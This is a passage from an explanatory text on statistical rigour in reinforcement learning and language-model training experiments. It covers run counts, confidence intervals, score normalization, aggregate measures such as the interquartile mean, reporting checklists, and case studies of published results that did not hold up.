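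One group of researchers began with a pilot of five runs for each algorithm. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, which most researchers would not call significant. They then used the two standard deviations to calculate how often the test would miss a true difference of 1,382. The miss rate was 51% with five runs each and 19% with ten. They had set a limit of 20%, so they chose ten. The larger experiment gave averages of 3,690 and 5,323 and a p-value of 0.0037.

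Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only if the version the researcher expects to win is better. By the same method, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten.

A rough formula gives the number of runs per algorithm directly:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided error rate of 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of finding the difference if it exists. Finding a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

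A small pilot gives a poor estimate of σ. Colas and colleagues give an example with a true standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.9. A researcher who knew this would plan 17 runs, but one who estimated a standard deviation of 0.6 from five pilot runs would plan only 7. They therefore recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final experiment larger than the formula requires, though for many researchers 20 runs would be the whole experiment. Setting Δ to the difference found in the pilot is also risky, because a lucky pilot makes the effect look larger and the planned experiment too small. It is better to set Δ to a difference that would matter to a user.

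### Several comparisons at once

A 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately. If a researcher tests a new method on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k and the method has no effect, about one game (26 × 0.05 = 1.3) should still show a significant difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any such false positive to at most 5%.

In the invented example, suppose the researcher compares A with five baselines, one of which is B. Each comparison then gets a fifth of the 5% error rate, or 1%, and so needs a 99% interval. For five runs, the multiplier rises from 2.776 to 4.604, and the interval for the paired difference widens from 2.8–11.2 to about 0.02–14. With only five runs, correcting for a sixth baseline would widen the interval enough to include zero, even with the same scores.

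The Bonferroni correction is valid whether or not the comparisons are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related, as when every baseline is compared with the same runs of algorithm A. The correction should count every comparison that could have led to the paper's claim, including those reported only in the appendix or not at all.

### A hundred runs on Atari 100k

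*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) tested how much published rankings depended on luck. Most papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs per game, and a few ten or twenty. They usually averaged each game's scores across runs and reported the median of those averages over the 26 games, with no uncertainty interval.

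Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with that many runs might have reported. The medians varied widely, and some published figures were far above or below what the algorithm achieves on average. OTR, a version of Rainbow for short training, had a higher published median than Data Efficient Rainbow, but the hundred runs suggested that Data Efficient Rainbow may be better.

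The median of a few runs is also biased, so the error does not average out over many papers. For SPR, the strongest of the five algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. That difference is about 36% of SPR's average advantage of 0.08 over one of the other algorithms.

To test how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Confirming a 25% gain in the median took 25 runs per game, and confirming a 10% gain took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. They conclude that medians on Atari 100k need 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly think sufficient. At the speeds that Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured for this benchmark, 100 runs on all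 26 games would occupy one processor for seven to fourteen months per algorithm.

At least one discrepancy came from scoring rather than luck, so more runs would not have corrected it. CURL had appeared to beat Data Efficient Rainbow, but the CURL paper scored its method by taking a maximum over evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Data Efficient Rainbow the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

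Their practical advice is to keep the number of runs small, between three and ten, and report an honest interval for the score over the whole suite. The stratified bootstrap does this by resampling the runs separately within each game before combining the games. Ten runs on 26 games supply 260 scores instead of ten, so the interval for the suite can be sound even when the interval for any one game is not. They checked this on 200 runs of Data Efficient Rainbow. With ten runs per game, the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow. (They also prefer the interquartile mean to the median, partly because it needs fewer runs.)

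### Ranking eight algorithms

Jordan and colleagues are much less optimistic. To find out how many runs a researcher needs to rank several algorithms over a set of environments, they ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small environments, more than 37 million runs in all, and treated the resulting distributions as the truth. The algorithms included PPO and two versions each of Sarsa(λ), Q(λ) and actor-critic, an older policy-gradient method. The environments were Mountain Car, Cartpole, Acrobot, three pinball tasks, and eight grids and chains of states.

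They then simulated an ordinary researcher's experiment 1,000 times for each sample size: 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment. In each trial they drew the runs, rescaled the scores against those of the other algorithms, combined the environments, and computed bootstrap intervals for all eight algorithms. A trial failed if any of the eight intervals missed the true value. A sound 95% procedure should fail in no more than 5% of trials.

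The environments were combined in two main ways, using uniform or adversarial weights. Uniform weights count every environment and reference algorithm equally. Adversarial weights come from the solution of a two-player game, which prevents any algorithm from ranking first just because the weights favor it.

The text of the paper and the caption of its failure-rate graph give different numbers of runs needed for reliable intervals. According to the text, the intervals were valid above 10 runs with adversarial weights, but only above 100 with uniform weights. The caption gives thresholds of 10 runs for fully adversarial weights, 50 for uniform weights, and 100 for a mixed version with adversarial weights on the environments only. Jordan and colleagues set 100 runs as the minimum for general benchmarking. By either account, intervals computed from five or ten runs with uniform weights are too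 narrow to trust.

The intervals for adversarial weights are reliable with few runs mainly because they are wide. At 100 runs they average about 0.18 wide, against 0.15 for uniform weights, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Jordan and colleagues tested whether such intervals can identify a winner by counting how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped the leader's. Adding environments reduced the number of possible winners, and so did removing algorithms unless the leader had a close rival. Because no algorithm won everywhere, finding the best one could take hundreds or thousands of runs, and 1,000 or more with adversarial weights.

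Several features of the simulation raise that number. Checking whether separate intervals overlap is a weak test, as the paired example shows. With an interval for the difference, one could often identify a winner with fewer runs. The correction for multiple comparisons is also severe. Jordan and colleagues first divided the error rate by the number of algorithms, found too many failures at small samples, and then divided it by the number of algorithms times the number of environments, which is 112. That leaves about 0.02% in each tail, so with 10,000 bootstrap samples, the two or so most extreme samples determine each end of the interval. Three of the algorithms also choose their step size at random, which adds variation that a tuned algorithm would not have.

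These features do not make small samples adequate, since the intervals failed too often even with the severe correction. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals worked with ten runs, largely because they tested something different. They checked each algorithm's interval separately, for summaries that ignore extreme scores, over 26 games. Jordan and colleagues needed all eight intervals to be right at once, and used the mean so that rare failures would count. Ten runs per game may therefore be enough to state one algorithm's typical score on a large suite, and still be far too few to establish which of eight algorithms is best.

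### Seeds in language-model training

Training runs for language models are expensive, and researchers often do only one. Several papers from 2026 report what happened when they did three.

Changing the seed sometimes has little effect on the results. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs on a small model that locates buttons and other elements on a screen. All three started from the same pretrained weights, which removes one major source of variation. They differed only in the choice and order of training prompts and in the random sampling of the model's answers. Accuracy varied between runs by at most 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points on the three tests.

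The largest variation was in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point gap between best and worst was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured in single runs. This control overturned five conclusions they had already written.

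Kirouane and Petrocheilos put their standard deviation of 4.4 points into the formula for the number of runs. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Neither was feasible for them. Even these numbers are very uncertain, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect could need anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per version. The two good runs and one collapse also look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If one run in three collapses, three runs will include no collapse about 30% of the time.

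Shared seeds can help here, as they do in the invented example. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares VEPO, a new method, with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, VEPO's average accuracy over 32 attempts was higher than GRPO's by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with seeds 0, 1 and 2. The paired t interval for the gain is about 1.8 to 2.6 points, and an unpaired one would be nearly three times as wide. Even with only three seeds, this is good evidence for a gain of about two points with these settings.

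*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows a less clear pattern. It compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, again with three seeds. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
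| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

With 256 attempts, both methods did best under seed 42, and Cue-GRPO won under every seed. The paired interval for its gain is about 0.8 to 6.0 points, while an unpaired interval would include zero. With one attempt, GRPO did worst under seed 42 and Cue-GRPO did best. The difference changes sign between seeds, and pairing makes its interval wider, although three seeds are too few to estimate the correlation between the methods reliably. The paper's main experiment used seed 42, which shows the largest gain on both measures, so reporting that run alone would have made Cue-GRPO look better than it does across all three.

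### When the runs cost too much

The obvious objection to this advice is that few laboratories have the computing power to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games under the standard protocol take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, for one algorithm. The objection is valid for large rankings, and Jordan and colleagues give it as one reason not to rely on them as the main evidence.

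Asking a smaller question can reduce the number of runs needed. Comparing two versions of one algorithm under shared seeds takes far fewer runs than ranking eight algorithms on 14 environments. Choosing a measure that the change should strongly affect also helps, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos chose such a measure after accuracy proved too noisy. Before fine-tuning, their model reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 answers to Greek questions, and afterwards it did so almost every time under all three seeds. Three runs are plenty for an effect of that size. The smaller question still has to be worth answering, and a user may care more about accuracy than about the language of the reasoning.

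Researchers can also use environments that take less compute, which lets them do more runs. PuddleWorld was enough to expose DQN's rare failures. But results may not carry over to another environment, as with the two versions of Hopper, so the extra runs still leave doubt about larger environments. This is usually a worthwhile compromise when the claim is about why an algorithm fails, but a claim that it plays Atari better still requires running it on Atari.

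The remaining option is to keep the few runs and weaken the claim. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method for shortening a model's answers with GRPO, over three seeds on one model. Accuracy was 68.7 for GRPO and 69.0 for QLPO, with standard deviations of about half a point, while the average answer shrank from 9,256 tokens to 6,753. The paper treats the accuracy difference as small relative to the variation between seeds and claims only that the answers are shorter. *The Illusion of Diversity* reports that VEPO gained 0.4 points over a stronger rival, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1, and describes VEPO as competitive, not better. An interval that includes zero does not prove that two methods are equal, but this one makes a difference of several points unlikely.

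Weaker claims can put authors at a disadvantage because reviewers often want a winner, but readers lose very little. A result from three runs with an honest interval can be combined with later results from other groups, provided the authors publish the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues ask.

Researchers can also try to make an algorithm's results vary less between runs. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that makes an agent act more randomly wherever its two value estimates disagree, so that separate runs stay more similar. On 18 continuous-control tasks, it cut the variance of returns between runs by about half, which would halve the number of runs needed for the same standard error, but agents learned somewhat more slowly. Because the method changes the algorithm it stabilises, it can't reduce the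 number of runs needed to compare existing algorithms.

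## Combining scores across environments and reporting them

The maximum score in Pong is 21, agents in Asterix collect thousands of points, and every return in Mountain Car is negative. An average of these scores would mostly reflect Asterix. Researchers therefore rescale scores before combining them, and both the rescaling method and the formula for combining the scores can change which algorithm ranks highest.

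### Putting scores on one scale

On Atari, most researchers use the human-normalized score:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}} .$$

Here "random" is the average score of an agent that moves at random, and "human" is the average score of the games tester employed for the 2015 DQN paper. A result of 0 matches random play, 1 matches the tester, and a negative number is worse than random. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around twenty episodes of at most five minutes each, so a score of 1 is the level of one practised player, not an expert. Later experiments often let agents play for up to thirty minutes, so a score above 1 can partly reflect the extra time.

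This rescaling treats all algorithms' scores in a game alike, so it can't change their order within that game, but it does change how much each game counts in an average. Suppose a random player scores 100 points in some game and the human scores 120. Every 20 points then add 1 to the normalized score, so an agent with 500 points gets 20 and an agent with none gets −5. If the human had scored 2,100, the agent with 500 points would get 0.2.

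Patterson and colleagues suggest using the best possible return $G^*$ and the worst return $G^-$ as reference points, where the researcher knows them:

$$\frac{G - G^-}{G^* - G^-} .$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the maze, where the best policy earns 0.86 and the worst earns 0, a return of 0.43 becomes 0.5. But nobody knows the best possible return for most Atari games.

Researchers can also divide by another algorithm's score, but Jordan and colleagues warn that the choice of that algorithm can favour one competitor over another. For example, if the worst possible score is 0 and X scores 10 and 40 in two environments while Y scores 20 in both, dividing by X's scores gives X an average of 1 and Y an average of 1.25. Dividing by Y's scores reverses these averages, so each algorithm loses when it is the reference. Jordan and colleagues instead use every algorithm in the comparison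 as a reference and average the results.

### Five ways to summarise the scores

Suppose three algorithms have these normalized scores in eight environments, with one run in each. The numbers are invented.

| Environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
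| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −5 |

The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle ones. When there are several runs per environment, researchers usually average each environment's runs first and take the median of those averages.

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all runs in all environments, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. For A, it discards 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 20, and averages 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to get 0.45.

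| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.85 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| IQM | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A is best and C is worst by the mean, but their positions are reversed by the IQM. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of published Atari agents also depends on the measure.

The probability of improvement compares two algorithms directly. It is the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y in an environment picked at random:

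$$\frac{P(X_1 > Y_1) + P(X_2 > Y_2) + \dots + P(X_M > Y_M)}{M} .$$

Each term is the chance that X wins in one of the $M$ environments, and a tie counts as half a win. C beats B in four environments, ties in one and loses in three, so the probability is 4.5/8, or 0.56. C beats A with probability 0.88. This measure ignores the size of a win, so C's collapse in the eighth environment costs it no more than a narrow loss would.

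A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every threshold τ, it gives the share of scores above τ:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[x_{m,n} > \tau\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of runs per environment and the bracket counts 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Researchers plot this share as a curve, one for each algorithm. All of A's and B's scores exceed 0, against seven of C's eight. Above 0.85 there are one of A's, four of B's and seven of C's, and above 1 there are one, two and none. If one curve were never below another, that algorithm would have at least as high a mean and IQM, and the choice between them would not matter. Here the curves cross, so a researcher who wants a single ranking has to decide which scores count most.

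### Whether to discard the extremes

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, which resample the runs within each environment. They object to the mean because a few environments can dominate it, as the eighth does for A. The median, by contrast, stays the same even if an algorithm scores zero in almost half the environments. It is also noisy, because on the 26 games of Atari 100k it depends directly on only two games. The IQM averages the middle half of all the scores, so a researcher needs fewer runs to estimate it precisely than for the median.

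The interquartile mean (IQM) can hide failures. With ten runs on each of 26 games, there are 260 scores, and the IQM discards the lowest 65. Those scores could be any amount lower without changing the result, and they could include every run on six games. Jordan and colleagues keep the mean because they want to find algorithms that work reliably on each problem.

Patterson and colleagues take a position between the two. They think the IQM makes sense across a collection of environments, because Atari games that are nearly trivial, like Pong, or nearly impossible without prior knowledge, like Montezuma's Revenge, can distort a comparison. They say the IQM's proponents told them it was designed for this use. But they warn that it can hide an algorithm's shortcomings within one environment. If fifteen of twenty runs score 0.9 and five score 0, the mean is 0.68 but the IQM is 0.9, even though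 an engineer who trains one agent has a one-in-four chance of getting a useless one.

Their argument for using the IQM across environments has a weakness. The IQM removes each algorithm's own extreme scores, which may come from different games, rather than removing the same games for every algorithm. In the example, the eighth environment is neither trivial nor impossible, yet the IQM discards both A's extremely high score and C's very low score there.

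Part of the dispute is about normalization. Jordan and colleagues rescale against other algorithms in a way that mostly keeps scores between 0 and 1, so no single environment can contribute a 20, as one can with human-normalized scores. Suppose the eighth environment is the game in which a random player scores 100 and the human 120. A then scored 500 points, B 124 and C 0. If 500 is the highest possible score and 0 the lowest, rescaling that environment by its best and worst returns gives 1, 0.25 and 0. The three means become 0.48, 0.73 and 0.79, which puts A, B and C in the same order as the IQM does. A researcher whose mean and IQM disagree should therefore check the reference scores before deciding which to believe.

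Agarwal and colleagues also offer a measure that counts failures. The optimality gap caps every score at 1 and reports how far the average falls short of 1. It is 0.53 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.84 for C, so B is best and C is worst. This measure suits a user who needs adequate performance in every environment and doesn't benefit from a very high score in one. The result depends on what a score of 1 represents, which on Atari is the score of one games tester.

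Castro, who proposed the IQM with Agarwal and others, would rather move away from aggregates altogether. He argues that the best hyperparameters, and the rankings that follow from them, vary widely between games, so any single number hides most of what an experiment could teach. He wants researchers to look for what the improved games have in common, check whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and test whether the gains persist when the hyperparameters change. Looking at the eighth column of the invented data would explain more than any summary. But game-by-game claims need more runs per game than most Atari experiments have, and a reader choosing between two algorithms for an unfamiliar task still wants some overall estimate.

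For a claim about a suite, a reasonable compromise is to choose one main summary before the runs, report the mean and the IQM side by side, and show the scores for each environment. A large gap between the two summaries means that a few scores matter a great deal. For a claim about a single environment, the mean and a plot of every run are safer than the IQM.

### Giving every environment the same weight

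All of these summaries treat environments equally, which can affect how algorithms rank. In the invented example, A's mean exceeds B's whenever the eighth environment has more than about 2% of the total weight. With equal weights, it has 12.5%.

Equal weights also favor agents that do well on the type of environment most common in the suite. Suppose agent X scores 1 in a shooting game and 0 in a maze game, and agent Y does the reverse. Both average 0.5. Adding two more shooting games that test the same skill raises X's average to 0.75 and lowers Y's to 0.25, although neither agent has changed.

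*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed a method called Nash averaging that removes this effect. It treats the table of scores as a game between two players. One picks a mixture of agents to get a high score, and the other picks a mixture of environments to keep the score low. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on alone. When there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. The equilibrium weights on the environments then replace the equal weights. In the shooting and maze example, the second player puts half the weight on the maze game and splits the other half among the three shooting games. X and Y tie at 0.5 again, and adding more copies would not change their scores.

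Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games, including DQN, Rainbow, a random player and a human. They rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The human tied with the best agents. They concluded that agents had seemed better than humans because the suite contained too many games that suited agents and too few that tested specifically human skills.

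The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent with a positive share of the mixture must have the same score at an equilibrium. A player can get a positive share by doing best in a few games where the other agents do badly, even while losing most of the rest. The result still shows that the claim of superhuman play depended on how the games were weighted, at least for the agents of 2018.

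Balduzzi and colleagues list several drawbacks of Nash averaging. The weights depend on which agents are in the table, so adding a new one can change the importance of every game. The equilibrium can also jump after a tiny change in the scores. Users can't adjust the weights, even when they have good reason to disagree with them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when data on many are available. Researchers also can't give an important task extra weight by repeating it, because copies of a task don't affect the result. For most papers, it is simpler to keep equal weights and check whether the conclusion holds when each environment, or each group of similar ones, is left out in turn.

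Leaving out environments can change the result of a comparison even when the statistics are careful. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* reanalyses the original data from SMAC, a set of StarCraft II combat scenarios. The data consist of five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Using performance profiles, the probability of improvement and bootstrap intervals, the paper finds that QMIX was better than its rival VDN, as SMAC's creators had claimed. On six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the same methods showed no difference in performance, and VDN learned faster. Many papers use about that many maps.

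### What a paper should report

Readers can check these choices only if the paper states them. Most of the items below are recommendations from Patterson and colleagues or from Castro.

- The version of each environment and of the software around it, and any setting that changes the task. Libraries have different defaults, and one name can cover two tasks, as with Meta-World's two sets of rewards.
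- The training length, in frames or decisions, and the reason for choosing it. DQN and Sarsa(λ) change places on Atari between 10 million and 200 million frames.
- The discount factor in training and the one in the reported score. Atari agents usually learn with a discount, but papers report undiscounted totals. At a discount of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% in training and in full in the score. The scoring discount has to be the same for every method, and it has to suit the task, since in the maze only the discount makes a short route score better than a long one.
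- The tuning budget for every method, including the baselines: how many settings, how many runs of each, and which environments. Otherwise readers can't tell a better idea from a longer search.
- The number of runs in each environment, and whether they are separate from the tuning runs. The winner's tuning score is usually too high.
- What the error bars show. For five runs with a standard deviation of 15.8, a band can extend 15.8 on either side of the average if it shows one standard deviation, 7.1 if it shows one standard error and 19.6 if it shows a 95% t interval. Patterson and colleagues also advise suspicion when the shading is narrower than the wobbles in the average curve itself.
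- Failed runs, with their number, the likely cause and how the paper scored them. Patterson and colleagues say that researchers should not drop a run whose weights diverged or repeat it with a new seed, because the failure may be a property of the algorithm. Giving such a run a very low score is one option, but after normalization that one number can dominate the mean, as C's −5 does.
- The raw score of every run in every environment, with the reference scores used to normalize it. A reader can then apply a different scale or summary, or combine the runs with someone else's.
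- The code. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* compared published scores for QMIX on one SMAC map. Some differences came from the environment's version and the training length, but others remained after the comparison allowed for everything the papers had described. Details that nobody wrote down probably account for part of the rest.

All of this fits in an appendix and needs almost no extra computing, apart from any runs that the researcher should have done anyway.

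### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences ask for part of this list. NeurIPS has had a checklist question about error bars since at least 2021, and Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, traces how the question grew. In 2023 NeurIPS asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. In 2024 it added guidelines asking authors to state what sources of variation the bars capture, how the bars were calculated, and, clearly, whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

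Recht thinks the original question was reasonable but objects to the growing set of rules, which he calls "statistics creep". His example of a "wildly variable result" is reinforcement learning in a robotics simulator, so the extra detail is easier to defend there than in fields with stable results. An unlabeled band could be any of the three in the list above, and the widest is nearly three times as wide as the narrowest.

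The requirement is still fairly weak. In the NeurIPS template for 2026 papers, the checklist doesn't count towards the page limit. According to *Paper information checklist*, an online copy of the instructions, reviewers see the answers and the conference publishes them with the paper. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and one of the sample justifications is that error bars would take too much computation. Patterson and colleagues reject this justification because they think a researcher who can't do enough runs should do a different experiment. Authors can also answer "yes" with three runs and correctly labelled error bars, although three runs may be too few to show much about the algorithm. The question does not cover failed runs, the discount or the scores for each environment.

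The evidence on whether authors comply is limited. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* reviewed 75 papers accepted between 2016 and 2022 at NeurIPS and other conferences. One third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they tested the agents during training or how many test episodes they used, and there was no standard number of runs. Use of the standard deviation increased, particularly in 2021. All of these papers appeared before the 2024 guidelines, so the review can't show whether the guidelines have had any effect.

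Some recent papers go well beyond the checklist. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) uses six benchmark suites to study how an agent should choose which of its past steps to learn from again. It reports gains over uniform sampling, pooled across tasks, and labels the error bars as 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. It also states that it summarizes the learning curve by the area under it, and discusses why this suits a claim about learning speed. One paper doesn't show how common such reporting is. To find out whether the 2024 guidelines changed anything, someone would have to repeat the multi-agent review on papers from before and after them, and compare the authors' checklist answers with what the papers contain.

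## Checking whether a published gain holds up

Few readers can repeat a paper's experiments, and reviewers rarely have time to, but both can catch many faulty comparisons by reading closely and perhaps rerunning the baseline once. It makes sense to check the baseline first, because a narrow confidence interval around a gain is meaningless if the baseline didn't work properly.

1. Compare the baseline's score with the score in the paper that introduced it, or with an independent measurement. A large shortfall needs an explanation before anything else in the paper matters.
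2. Find out how the authors tuned the baseline, and whether its code works as intended. SimPLe's lead over Rainbow vanished once another group retuned Rainbow for short training.
3. Check that every method used the same environment version, settings and training length. Most of MOORE's published lead on Meta-World came from a different set of rewards.
4. Compare the gain with the variation between runs. The hundred-run study of Atari 100k showed how easily luck can reorder published rankings.
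5. Look for the gain in another environment, ideally one that the authors had no chance to tune on.

The first three checks mostly involve reading. The fourth needs the score of every run, which a reviewer can ask for. The fifth often takes new experiments, so it makes sense to leave it until the gain has passed the others.

### Soft Actor-Critic on Half Cheetah

Patterson and colleagues worked through several of these checks on a well-known result. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with DDPG on Half Cheetah, using five runs and plotting the average return with shading from the worst run to the best. Patterson and colleagues used SAC's original code and published hyperparameters. The paper did not list DDPG's hyperparameters, so they had to piece together its set-up. A discussion on the code's GitHub page pointed to the DDPG program in RLLab, an older library, with settings similar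 to SAC's.

The first replication followed the paper's description of the experiment but used 30 runs. SAC's average return was lower than the published one, and its runs varied more. DDPG's result depended on which of two environment wrappers was used. The RLLab wrapper appears to contain a bug that makes the algorithm treat a time limit as a true end of the episode, even when the user has switched that behaviour off. Nobody outside the original team knows which wrapper the 2018 experiment used, so the bug may or may not have affected DDPG's published result.

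Next they read SAC's code and found three details the paper had not reported. One was that the agent picks its first 10,000 actions at random. The other two, a penalty on the policy and a rescaling of the actions, do not affect the type of policy SAC was using, so the random actions were the most likely cause of the shortfall. When they added them, SAC's average closely matched the published one, though its results still varied more from run to run than the published ones.

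They then deliberately kept only the best 5 of the 30 seeds for each agent, which they call bad practice. This came closest to the published curves. The match doesn't show that SAC's inventors selected their seeds, because shading from worst to best is usually narrower with fewer runs. If returns are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of 5 runs averages about 2.3 standard deviations, against 4.1 for 30. The best 5 of 30 span only about one standard deviation, and their average is about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean. Ordinary sampling could therefore explain part of the original plot's narrow shading, and a lucky set of five could explain more.

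Finally, they ran their own comparison, with 30 runs, 95% bootstrap intervals and a tuned DDPG. Without the random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The random phase significantly improved both algorithms. If the 2018 experiment gave that phase only to SAC, part of SAC's apparent advantage came from 10,000 random actions that any algorithm could have taken.

The re-evaluation gave DDPG some benefit of hindsight. It took DDPG's hyperparameters from a later library and used simpler exploration noise, whose advantages other researchers published only in 2018, around the same time as the SAC paper. SAC's inventors could hardly have known about those advantages. The result also covers only one environment, so it undermines one published comparison but doesn't show how the two algorithms rank in other environments.

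### The score before training

The essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines the scores that seven widely shared papers reported for their language models before reinforcement learning. It compares them with the official Qwen results and with standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the reported scores were far lower than those measured elsewhere. In quite a few, even the score after reinforcement learning was lower than the score others had measured for the same model without it.

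A published gain may have ordinary causes, such as a poor prompt, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a tight limit on answer length, or a checker that can't find the answer in the response. If training mostly adapts the model to these conditions, better evaluation settings would produce the same gain without training.

Their first case was the surprising claim that random rewards improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. The model scored 49.4 before training in their tests, but 64.3 in those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. The table recalculates the gains from the higher score.

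| Reward for | Score after training | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the answer format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Matching the right answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short note on the paper, made the same kind of correction and also concluded that some of the gain remains. But this correction compares models run under different settings. The settings that raised the untrained model's score to 64.3 might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case the correction would understate the gain. The only clean test is to run the trained and untrained models under the same good settings. That requires the trained weights, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release them along with the model's individual answers.

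Two weeks after the essay appeared, Shao and colleagues posted a full paper with an appendix on prompts. It gives these scores for the untrained model on MATH-500:

| Prompt | Score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
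| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

The two groups' results for the model therefore roughly agree when they use the same prompt. The low score of 49.4 came from the default prompt supplied by Qwen's developers, which was a reasonable choice. Formatting can't fully explain the differences in score, because the table shows that the filler text produced fewer readable answers than the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues but a higher score.

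The companion post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes the results as robust across prompts. The final scores are, since training with three of the five prompts led to similar performance, but the gains are not. If training ends near 78 from either start, the gain from correct rewards is about 29 points with the default prompt and about 15 with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. A gain reported for only one prompt therefore reflects the choice of prompt as much as the method.

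Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026. They kept the 21.4-point gain from random rewards but now attribute it to a side effect of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the reward carries no information. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as Python code without running them, and such answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of code answers from 65% to over 90%. When the team removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped on average. The conference version, also called *Spurious Rewards*, now argues that such gains are not real improvements in ability and recommends training with a meaningless reward as a control.

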